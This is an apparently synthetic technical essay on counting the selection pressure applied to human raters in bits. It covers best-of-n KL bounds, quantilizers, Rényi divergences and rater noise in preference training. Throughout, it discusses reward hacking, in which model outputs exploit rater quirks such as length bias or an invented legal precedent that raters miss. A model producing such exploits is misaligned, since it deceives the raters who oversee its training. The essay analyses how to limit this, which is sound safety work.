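# Counting the optimization applied to human raters in bits of selection

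## How a choice among n candidates is counted in bits

Companies that build language models train them partly on human choices. A model writes several answers to the same request, called *candidates*, and a person, called a *rater*, picks the best one. Each such choice is a *judgment*. The company then adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen one more likely. Companies rely on this method where no automatic test can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a legal memo.

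Most often the rater sees two candidates. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard training methods that use such pairwise choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score a rater would give an answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. In direct preference optimization, the developer trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

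Some of the errors raters make follow a pattern. For example, a busy rater may prefer a padded answer to a shorter one that is just as good, because the padding makes it look thorough. A *quirk* is a feature that raises a rater's score without making the output better, and an *exploit* is an output that wins a judgment because of a quirk. Yang and colleagues tested for a length effect among practising lawyers. They had a model write legal work at several levels of quality, and in almost every pair the better piece was also longer. They then had the model rewrite the weaker piece to be longer than the stronger one, and showed the new pairs to lawyers who had judged the old ones. Over 300 judgments, the share favouring the stronger piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Length bias may not explain the whole drop, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed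 more than the length.

The bias is milder in ordinary preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were slightly longer than rejected ones on average, a "consistent but modest" bias. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the data. It also cites work in which raters favoured answers that matched their own beliefs.

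A rater who picks one of n candidates gives one of n possible replies, and recording that reply takes at most log2 n bits. That is at most one bit for a pair and ten bits for 1,024 candidates. People disagree about whether so small a number also limits how strongly training can exploit raters' quirks, partly because they use "bits" for at least three different things: this log2 n ceiling, how far selection shifts a model's output probabilities, and how much a choice reveals about the rater.

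### Bits, nats and the base distribution

A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the possibilities. Learning that a playing card is red gives one bit, and learning that it is a heart gives two, because only a quarter of the deck is hearts. In general, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log2(1/p) bits. Papers on language models mostly use the natural logarithm, ln, which measures information in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

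Any such count needs starting probabilities. For a language model, these are the *base distribution*, the probability that the model produces each possible output before any selection. The distribution depends on the request. If a user asks for the capital of France, a few short replies have most of the probability, while a request for a poem spreads it over so many texts that the model will almost never write the same one twice.

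### Yudkowsky's measure

In a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. His method requires a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure of how common each outcome would be if nothing were steering the result. The optimization power of a process is the negative base-two logarithm of the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached. If that share is one in a trillion, the optimization power is about 40 bits.

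*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, gives a smaller example. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, because the top two outcomes are one quarter of the eight. The review also replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, so that two bits means a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well by default.

Critics have challenged the measure's default distribution. In the discussion under the review, one reader pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is most of the problem. This objection is much weaker for language models, because the model's base distribution is a natural default and a developer can compute the probability of any text.

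Two other complaints about the measure also apply here. It uses only the order of outcomes, so an answer slightly better than the rest gets the same number of bits as one that is vastly better, if the two are equally rare. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the process needed. In a choice among n candidates, the number of attempts is n, and the log2 n ceiling is one way to account for it.

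The ranking is the rater's own. If the rater likes padding, padded answers rank high, and a process that finds them scores as many bits as one that finds good answers.

When applied to one output, the measure reflects luck as well as selection. If a single output is drawn from the base distribution without selection, and scores never tie, the share of outputs at least as good as it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of that share averages one nat, or 1.44 bits. The better of two draws averages 2.16 bits. A single pairwise judgment can therefore yield an output that measures more than one bit without exceeding the one-bit limit on selection between two candidates, because on average 1.44 of the 2.16 bits would be present by chance. Measuring the selection alone requires comparing the distribution of outputs after selection with the distribution before it.

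### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The usual way to compare the distributions of outputs before and after selection is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the base-2 logarithm of each output's probability after selection divided by its probability before. Hilton and Gao (2022) describe it as measuring "how much optimization we have done" and mention a case in which it agrees with Yudkowsky's measure. If a developer keeps drawing outputs until one lands in the top quarter of the ranking, each output in that quarter becomes four times as likely as before, and the rest have zero probability. The logarithm is two for every selected output, so the KL divergence is two bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

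*Best-of-n* is a softer rule that draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The arithmetic is the same whether the score comes from a rater or a reward model. This simple method can compete with full training. Hilton and Gao report that in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

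Since best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, a first guess for its KL divergence is ln n nats. The exact value, for continuous scores without ties, is a little lower:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n nats

The derivation is short.

1. Replace each output's score with its rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores lower. For a fresh draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
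2. The winner's rank lies below u only if all n candidates' ranks do, which happens with probability u^n. The winner's rank therefore has density n·u^(n−1).
3. The base density of the rank is 1, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) contains the same factor.
4. The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of this factor, ln n + (n−1)·ln u.
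5. For a single draw, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest −ln u of n draws, and the smallest of n such variables has mean 1/n. The average of ln u over winners is therefore −1/n, and substituting it gives the formula.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the result by a similar reduction to exponential variables. The subtracted term, (n−1)/n, is always less than one nat. It appears because best-of-n only approximates a clean cut at the top 1/n of the distribution, and the winner often falls somewhat below that cutoff.

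The log2 n ceiling needs no assumption about scores. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove that no rule for picking one of n independent draws can make any outcome more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. A rule can only pick an outcome that appears among the draws, and the chance that an outcome appears at least once in n draws is at most n times its chance in one. So whether a rater chooses by careful reading, by length or on a whim, the log-ratio of any output's probability after selection to its probability before is at most log2 n bits, and so is the average of that log-ratio, the KL divergence.

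| Candidates (n) | Ceiling, log2 n (bits) | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | KL divergence of best-of-n (bits) | Win rate against an unselected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.93 | 8.56 | 99.9% |

The last column shows how often the winner would outscore one fresh draw from the base distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this rate is at most n/(n+1). Without ties, the rate equals n/(n+1), because the fresh draw has one chance in n+1 of outscoring all n candidates.

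A pairwise choice, the most common kind of judgment, can apply at most one bit of selection, and on average it applies only 0.28 bits. With n = 2, selection multiplies an output's probability by 2u, where u is the fraction of outputs ranked below it. Outputs at the very top become almost twice as likely, which is the full bit. An output in the middle is exactly as likely as before, and the bottom tenth of the distribution keeps a tenth of its old probability. The 0.28 bits is the base-2 logarithm of this factor averaged over winners, so an exploit that outranks nearly everything else still becomes almost twice as likely.

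At larger n, each doubling of n adds one bit to the ceiling and nearly one bit to the KL divergence. Because this growth is so slow, best-of-n is poorly suited to heavy optimization. On tasks such as summarization, Hilton and Gao typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. They estimated that best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to match that.

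### When the formula overstates the movement

Papers on best-of-n long treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the base model's. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower.

The first counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. With two candidates, the KL divergence is 0.19 bits, while the formula gives 0.28. As n grows, the probability of the better output rises from one half toward one, so it can at most double. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds one bit (ln 2 nats), while the formula gives 4.58 bits at n = 64 and keeps growing.

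The gap comes from repeated outputs. Once the best available output is almost sure to be among the candidates, drawing more of them changes almost nothing. Beirami and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on the product of n and the base probability of the winning output. The formula is close to exact when this product is far below one, but when it is far above one the gap can be large, and it grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the product. They also show that the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the model's likeliest output. If every possible wording of a long answer has a probability below one in a billion, the gap at n = 64 is less than a hundred-thousandth of a nat.

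Beirami and colleagues ran Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts from a public instruction set and scored each response by its likelihood under the model. On prompts with short answers, such as the one about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates.

The true KL divergence can also rise in steps as n grows. In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At moderate n, the selected output is almost always the best of the four common ones, and the KL divergence levels off near two bits. It climbs again at around 10,000 candidates, when the rare output becomes likely to appear, and ends a little above 13 bits. The formula gives a smooth curve without the plateau or the jump.

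Tied scores have much the same effect as repeated outputs. Mroueh's proof shows that the formula is exact when scores are continuous but only an upper bound when they come in steps. If a rater marks answers only as acceptable or unacceptable and finds half of them acceptable, selection can at most restrict the model to the acceptable half, which is one bit however many candidates the rater sees. Because the formula errs on the high side, it is a cautious cap on how far best-of-n has moved a model.

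### What a choice reveals about the rater

Researchers who build machines that learn a person's preferences measure a different quantity, which is how much a choice reveals about the person who made it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), on robots that learn what a user wants by asking for comparisons, calculates this information as the robot's uncertainty about which option the person will pick, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences exactly. Some would remain because people waver between options they like about equally. A pairwise question gives at most one bit of this information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes, and the amount tends to shrink as the robot learns.

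The log2 n ceiling also applies to information about the rater, since nobody can be more than log2 n bits uncertain about which of n options a person will pick. Below that ceiling, information about the rater can differ from KL divergence. Both are zero when a rater chooses between two candidates by tossing a coin. Now suppose a rater has a fixed taste for either longer or shorter answers, and the developer considers the two equally likely. The developer learns which it is from the first judgment, gaining one bit about the rater, while selection by that taste moves the distribution by 0.28 bits. If the developer already knows that the rater always picks the longer answer, the judgment adds no information, but selection still moves the model toward longer answers by 0.28 bits. A budget measured in information about the rater would not count that shift.

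## The case for limiting the number of candidates

One argument for keeping the number of candidates, n, small is that raters will then seldom see rare exploits. Suppose a model drafts legal memos and, on rare occasions, invents a precedent that settles the case, and raters never catch it. They will prefer such a memo to every honest one, but they can choose it only if it is among the candidates, and a short list will almost never contain one. This protection does not depend on the raters' skill, and the developer needs to know only that exploits are rare, not what they are.

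### A limit on how often exploits win

Let p be the probability that a single candidate is an exploit. The reasoning behind the log2 n ceiling applies to the whole set of exploits as well as to single outputs, so the winner is an exploit with probability at most np. The winner can be an exploit only if the batch contains one, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances, since the sum includes every batch with an exploit and counts those with two exploits twice.

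Like the ceiling, the bound holds however the choice is made, even if someone picks exploits on purpose. It also holds when the candidates depend on each other, as they do when a developer asks the model for several different answers. It requires only that each candidate, taken alone, has probability p of being an exploit.

For independent draws, the exact limit is slightly lower. The probability that no candidate is an exploit is (1−p)^n, so the winner is an exploit with probability at most 1−(1−p)^n. The probability equals this limit if the rater always picks an exploit when there is one. Beirami and colleagues use the same expression, applied to single outputs, in one of their upper bounds on KL divergence. Dependence between candidates can raise or lower the chance that at least one is an exploit. If p is 30% and there are two candidates, that chance is 51% when the draws are independent,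 60% if the two are never both exploits, and 30% if the second is always a copy of the first.

These differences hardly matter for rare exploits. If one output in a million is an exploit, choosing between two candidates selects an exploit at most once in 500,000 judgments. The limit rises to about once in 15,600 with 64 candidates and about once in 980 with 1,024. The same bound can be found in bits by subtraction. Selecting a one-in-a-million output with certainty takes 19.9 bits, and a choice among 64 candidates supplies at most 6. That leaves 13.9 bits, which corresponds to a chance of at most about one in 15,600.

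Exploits also differ in how much harm they do, and a similar argument limits the expected harm. The winner is one of the n candidates, so if no candidate's harm is negative, the winner's harm is at most the total for all n. The expected total is n times the expected harm of one candidate, so selection can raise expected harm at most n-fold. If errors in unselected memos cost a law firm 50 cents per memo on average, errors in memos chosen from 64 candidates cost at most $32 per memo on average, whatever the raters prefer.

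### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

These bounds rest on the largest factor by which selection can multiply an output's probability. The logarithm of that factor is one member of a family of measures called *Rényi divergences*. If P(y) is the probability of output y after selection and Q(y) its probability before, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = 1/(α−1) · log Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α)

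where the sum runs over all outputs. Raising α gives more weight to the outputs whose probability has grown the most. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio counts, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes the result as "worst-case regret".

Mroueh gives a bound on this divergence for best-of-n at every order:

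D_α ≤ 1/(α−1) · log( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) )

For n = 64, the Rényi divergence is 4.58 bits at order 1, where it equals the KL divergence given by the earlier formula. It rises to 5.01 bits at order 2, 5.63 at order 10 and 5.93 at order 100, and approaches the log2 n ceiling of 6 bits as the order increases.

A limit on how much more likely any single output can become also applies to any group of outputs. If no output becomes more than 64 times as likely, neither does the set of all exploits. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) gives this equivalence for a symmetric version of the measure, which also limits how much rarer an output can become.

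A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection because KL divergence is an average, and one rare exploit can account for most of it. Suppose a different training method can move the model by 4.58 bits, the same as best-of-64, and shifts as much probability as possible onto a one-in-a-million exploit. The exploit can then make up 27% of the model's outputs. It contributes 0.272 × 18.05, or 4.91 bits, and the other outputs, which all become somewhat less likely, subtract 0.33 bits, for a total of 4.58.

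The chi-squared divergence falls in between. It averages, over the base distribution, the squared difference between each output's probability ratio and 1. Mroueh's bound on it for best-of-n is (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is 31.25 for 64 candidates. For each quantity, the table shows how common a one-in-a-million exploit could become if a developer limited only that quantity to its best-of-64 value.

| Quantity the developer limits | Value for best-of-64 | Highest possible share of exploits |
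|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.58 bits | 27% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 31.25 | 0.56% |
| Rényi divergence of infinite order | 6 bits | 0.0064% |

This matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback usually limits how far the model moves with a penalty on KL divergence. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1, ordinary outputs all score zero, and the one-in-a-million exploit scores 14. The exponential of 14 is about 1.2 million, so the exploit makes up about 55% of the policy's outputs. With best-of-64, the exploit's share stays below one in 15,600 however high it scores, because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

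*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of score distributions with more very high scores than a bell curve, best-of-n avoids the severe failures that can occur under a KL penalty.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a decision rule on this kind of limit in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*. An AI following the rule, called a quantilizer, ranks possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. If an operator asks an AI to reduce cancer rates, a plan that makes people die of something else first might score well. People almost never act on such plans, so a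 quantilizer would rarely choose one.

The cost bound takes two steps:

1. Actions in the top fraction q keep their relative probabilities, and together they must now add up to 1 instead of q. Each one's probability is therefore multiplied by 1/q, and every other action's falls to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.
2. The expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. If costs are never negative and no probability grows by more than 1/q, the sum cannot grow by more than 1/q either.

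A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same cost limit achieves a higher expected score. A rule that meets the limit for every possible cost must meet it when only one action has a cost, so it cannot multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. To maximize the expected score under this cap, the rule gives the top action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. They do so after the top fraction q, apart from an adjustment for any action that straddles the cutoff.

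With q = 1/n, a quantilizer has the same ceiling as best-of-n, but it reaches that ceiling for every output it can select, while best-of-n reaches it only at the very top of the score range. Beirami and colleagues analysed an equivalent procedure that draws outputs until one reaches a set score. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is log2(1/q) bits, and it beats a fresh draw from that distribution with probability 1 − q/2 when scores do not tie.

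| n | Ceiling for both, and KL divergence of the quantilizer (bits) | KL divergence of best-of-n (bits) | Win rate, quantilizer | Win rate, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 99.95% | 99.90% |

The quantilizer therefore gains more score than best-of-n for the same worst-case guarantee. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n does better. A quantilizer held to 0.28 bits wins 58.8% of comparisons, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%, and Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. A developer worried about rare disasters has reason to prefer the quantilizer, while one who mainly wants to preserve the model's general behaviour has reason to prefer best-of-n.

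Drawing until an output passes the cutoff takes n draws on average, but about one run in twenty takes more than 3n. The rater also has to hold every output to a fixed standard, which is a different task from picking the best of a batch. A batch version avoids both problems. The developer draws 640 candidates, the rater marks the ten best, and the developer picks one of those ten at random. No candidate is chosen with probability above one in ten, so the limit on exploits is 64p, the same as for best-of-64, while the win rate rises from 98.5% to 99.1%. The drawback is that the rater has to read 640 memos. The example shows that the number of candidates is only a stand-in for what matters, the largest factor by which selection can raise an output's probability.

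*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses a stricter limit, under which an AI may answer only from a short list of replies its operators believe are safe.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, which a program could do by parking on a hill. In the second, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could raise their score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted against them. Carey's quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

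In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than reinforcement learning on the misleading score. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better at hopping than plain imitation of all of them, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball, one of those two, was the only task that met the conditions of the cost bound, so the bound was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help. The experiments do not test the bound, because the trained programs only approximated a true quantilizer.

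### What the guarantee assumes

The bound applies to one judgment over candidates from a fixed base distribution. After a developer trains the model on the winners, the next judgment starts from a new distribution in which p may be higher. The developer also has to establish that p is small, which is hard. To be 95% confident that exploits are rarer than one in a million, someone has to inspect about three million outputs and find no exploits, without being fooled by the ones that fool the raters. Because p depends on the request, finding no exploits in answers to contract questions proves little about tax advice.

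An audit of 3,000 outputs is more realistic, but it supports only a p of about one in a thousand, which makes the bound for 64 candidates 6.4%. The bound is uninformative for common quirks. If a tenth of all answers contain padding that raters like, np reaches 1 at ten candidates. A low p also doesn't apply to a model that shapes its candidates to please the rater.

The cost bound also requires that costs never be negative, so the developer cannot offset harms against benefits. Even if the value that the score misses averages zero in the base distribution, that average may combine large gains with large losses, and selection could keep the losses and discard the gains. MIRI's announcement mentions this weakness, saying that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

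Carey proved a version of the bound for this case. If the hidden value averages zero and never exceeds $100, then its shortfall from $100 is never negative and averages $100. Selection among 64 candidates can raise that average to at most $6,400, so the hidden value averages no less than minus $6,300. If the hidden value has no upper limit, there is no guarantee. But if it has a lower limit and no upper one, Carey showed that the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-scoring action or imitating the base distribution, and that quantilizing gives a worse one.

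Best-of-n has an advantage over many other ways of combining a score with imitation in that it never selects an output that the base distribution could not have produced. Carey proved that a rule that sometimes takes actions outside the base distribution can do unlimited damage, since the base distribution gives no evidence about how much harm those actions would do.

### What a small n gives up

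The np bound applies to excellent outputs as much as to exploits. If the model writes a brilliant memo once in a million attempts, a rater who sees 64 candidates will find one at most once in about 15,600 judgments. To have an even chance of including one, the developer has to draw about 693,000 candidates, and the bound then allows a one-in-a-million exploit to be selected up to 69% of the time. A developer who caps n is therefore assuming that worthwhile improvements are common in the base distribution and that exploits are rare.

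For many tasks, limiting the number of candidates is a reasonable bet. Going from 64 to 1,024 candidates raises the win rate only from 98.5% to 99.9%, while the bound on exploits rises sixteenfold. But like Yudkowsky's measure, win rates don't measure how much better the best answers are. If only one memo in a hundred makes the winning argument, a set of 64 candidates will include such a memo 47% of the time, and a set of 1,024 will almost always include one.

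Most of the experiments that favour a moderate n concern learned scorers. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse above 16 candidates when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, a rate similar to real disagreement among raters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers the explanation that a learned score may be accurate only for typical outputs, and the winners become less typical as n grows.

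A larger n does not always reduce true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns that true quality can follow as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A moderate cap is ideal when quality rises and then falls, but it may leave quality near its lowest point when quality falls and then rises. The paper also proposes drawing a random number of candidates, which lets a developer set selection strengths between those given by whole values of n. The np bound still holds with the average number of candidates in place of n.

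Some researchers prefer changing the scoring or the selection rule to capping n. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the score of outputs that look unusual for the base model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) keeps the score unchanged and limits the chi-squared divergence during selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate instead of average quality and propose a variant of best-of-n that provably removes the harm from errors in the scorer. These methods can benefit more from a large set of candidates, but the penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*, for example, protects only against exploits that it detects as unusual. A cap on n also limits undetected exploits, provided they are rare.

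## The case for counting information about the raters instead

One view is that a developer should measure how much a choice depends on what the particular rater happens to like, and stop worrying about the number of candidates, n. A cap on n is based on log2 n, which counts any choice among 64 memos as up to six bits of pressure on the raters' weaknesses. But if one memo is plainly the best, nearly every rater picks it for its quality, and if two memos are equally good, the choice may come down to chance. A choice can reward a rater's quirk only to the extent that it depends on that rater's tastes.

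Theorists often assume that raters have no quirks. For example, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse a chooser who always finds the best candidate, so that every bit of the choice concerns quality. A rater who chooses by tossing a coin conveys nothing about quality. Real raters fall between these extremes, and mutual information measures how much their choices reveal about quality.

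### Mutual information

The *mutual information* between two uncertain quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the average of log2(1/p) over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. With H for entropy, and H(X|Y) for the entropy of X that remains once Y is known, the mutual information is

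I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ P(x,y) · log( P(x,y) / (P(x)·P(y)) )

Each term of the sum compares how often x and y occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. If the two quantities are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is zero, so the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a rater compares two memos, one better than the other, and the better one is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The rater picks the better memo 75% of the time, whichever side it is on. Before the choice, the developer has one bit of uncertainty about which memo is better. Afterwards the developer can be 75% confident in the chosen memo, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the judgment has conveyed 0.19 bits. The sum gives the same answer. Correct choices occur 1.5 times as often as they would if choice and quality were unrelated, and wrong ones half as often, which gives 0.75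 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19. If the rater picks at random, the judgment conveys no information about which memo is better.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to work out how many comparisons it takes to show that people prefer one model to another. It measures the information in each judgment by its KL divergence from a fair coin. A judgment carries 0.19 bits when one model wins 75% of the time but only 0.03 bits when it wins 60%, because near an even split the information grows with the square of the win rate's distance from 50%.

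### How noisy real judgments are

For most tasks nobody knows the true ordering, so researchers measure how often raters agree. If two raters each match the true ordering with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1−a)².

| Chance of matching the true ordering | How often two such raters agree | Information about the ordering (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
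| 60% | 52% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three raters who chose between pairs of responses agreed 57.6% of the time on average. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 70% and 0.11 bits per judgment. Two of the raters agreed with each other on only 49.1% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Other tasks are far less noisy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between the scores of nine people who rated model-written responses.

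The noise also depends on how close the candidates are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, one rater saw a tie where the other had a preference. Forcing raters to choose in such cases probably produces nearly random answers. Lee found many near-ties on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgments, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. For those pairs, each judgment conveyed at most 0.03 bits about which model people prefer.

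People disagree partly by chance and partly because their tastes differ in lasting ways, and asking the same person again helps to separate the two. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every mismatch was a reversal, we would expect this rate from people whose judgments match their own stable preference 80% of the time, and each judgment would then give 0.28 bits of information about that preference. (The best-of-two KL divergence is also 0.28 bits, but only by coincidence.) Agreement was 73.9% where people had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

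Chance plays a large part, but people also differ in stable ways. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), participants rated emotional scenarios, and a person's departures from the consensus on one half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their departures on the other half. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were. They were highly consistent when they saw a pair again but agreed only modestly with one another. Neither study asked for preferences between AI outputs.

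The table assumes symmetric errors, which is doubtful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the same person scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. For the median rater, 56.4% of such score pairs were at least 15 points apart. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which would not happen if their errors cancelled out.

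### Russo and Zou's bound

The main theoretical support for counting information comes from statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) studies analysts who compute many results and report the most striking one. An analyst might test 2,000 genes for a correlation with weight loss and report the highest correlation. That correlation will tend to be lower in a new sample, because it was partly due to chance.

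Let φ_1, …, φ_n be the estimates from one dataset and μ_1, …, μ_n their true values, meaning their averages over many fresh datasets. The analyst reports estimate number T. The expected selection bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T, and Russo and Zou prove that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ · √(2·I(T; φ))

Here I(T; φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the whole set of estimates, and σ describes the noise in a single estimate. The theorem requires that large errors be about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or rarer. The proof takes four steps:

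1. Let Δ_i be the average of φ_i − μ_i over the cases in which the analyst picks estimate i. The bias is the average of Δ_i over picks.
2. Under the condition on large errors, a shift of Δ in an estimate's average requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats from its ordinary distribution.
3. The mutual information is the average, over picks, of the KL divergence between the distribution of all the estimates given the pick and their ordinary distribution. This is at least the divergence for the picked estimate alone, so I is at least the average of Δ²/(2σ²).
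4. The average of Δ² is at least the square of the average of Δ. Therefore I is at least the squared bias divided by 2σ², and rearranging gives the bound.

The number of candidates, n, sets only an upper limit on I(T; φ). Since I(T; φ) = H(T) − H(T|φ), it cannot exceed H(T), the entropy of the choice, which reaches its maximum of ln n when all n options are equally likely. If the analyst chooses T without looking at the estimates, knowing them doesn't help predict the choice, so I(T; φ) is zero. The bias is also zero, because a lucky estimate is no more likely to be chosen than an unlucky one.

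When the estimates are independent normal noise and the analyst picks the highest, I equals ln n, and the bound becomes nearly exact as n grows. But mutual information can overstate the bias. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses one estimate only to decide which of the others to report. The choice then depends entirely on noise, and I is close to its maximum, but the reported estimate is unbiased because its own noise didn't affect the choice.

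### From estimates to raters

We can apply the theorem to judgments by holding the candidates fixed and drawing a rater at random from a pool. Let φ_i be the score this rater would give candidate i at that moment, μ_i the average score across the pool, and T the rater's pick. The bias is then how much a rater overrates their pick compared with the pool.

Suppose raters' scores for the same memo vary with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. At the ceiling of ln n, the bound on the bias is 11.8 points for two candidates and 28.8 points for 64. If the pool rates all the memos equally on average, and the individual scores are independent and normal, the actual biases are 5.6 and 23.4 points.

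The main advantage of this approach is that the bound falls when raters agree. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 noisy estimates of which only one had a true value above zero. As that value rose, the choice became more predictable, and its entropy and the bias both fell. If 99% of a pool would pick the same memo out of 1,024, the entropy of the choice is at most 0.18 bits and the bound is 5 points, whereas counting candidates gives 10 bits and 37 points. The bound also falls when something other than the rater's tastes shortens the list. If a program checks citations and discards all but two of 1,024 memos before the rater sees any, the rater's tastes affect only the choice between those two, and I is at most one bit.

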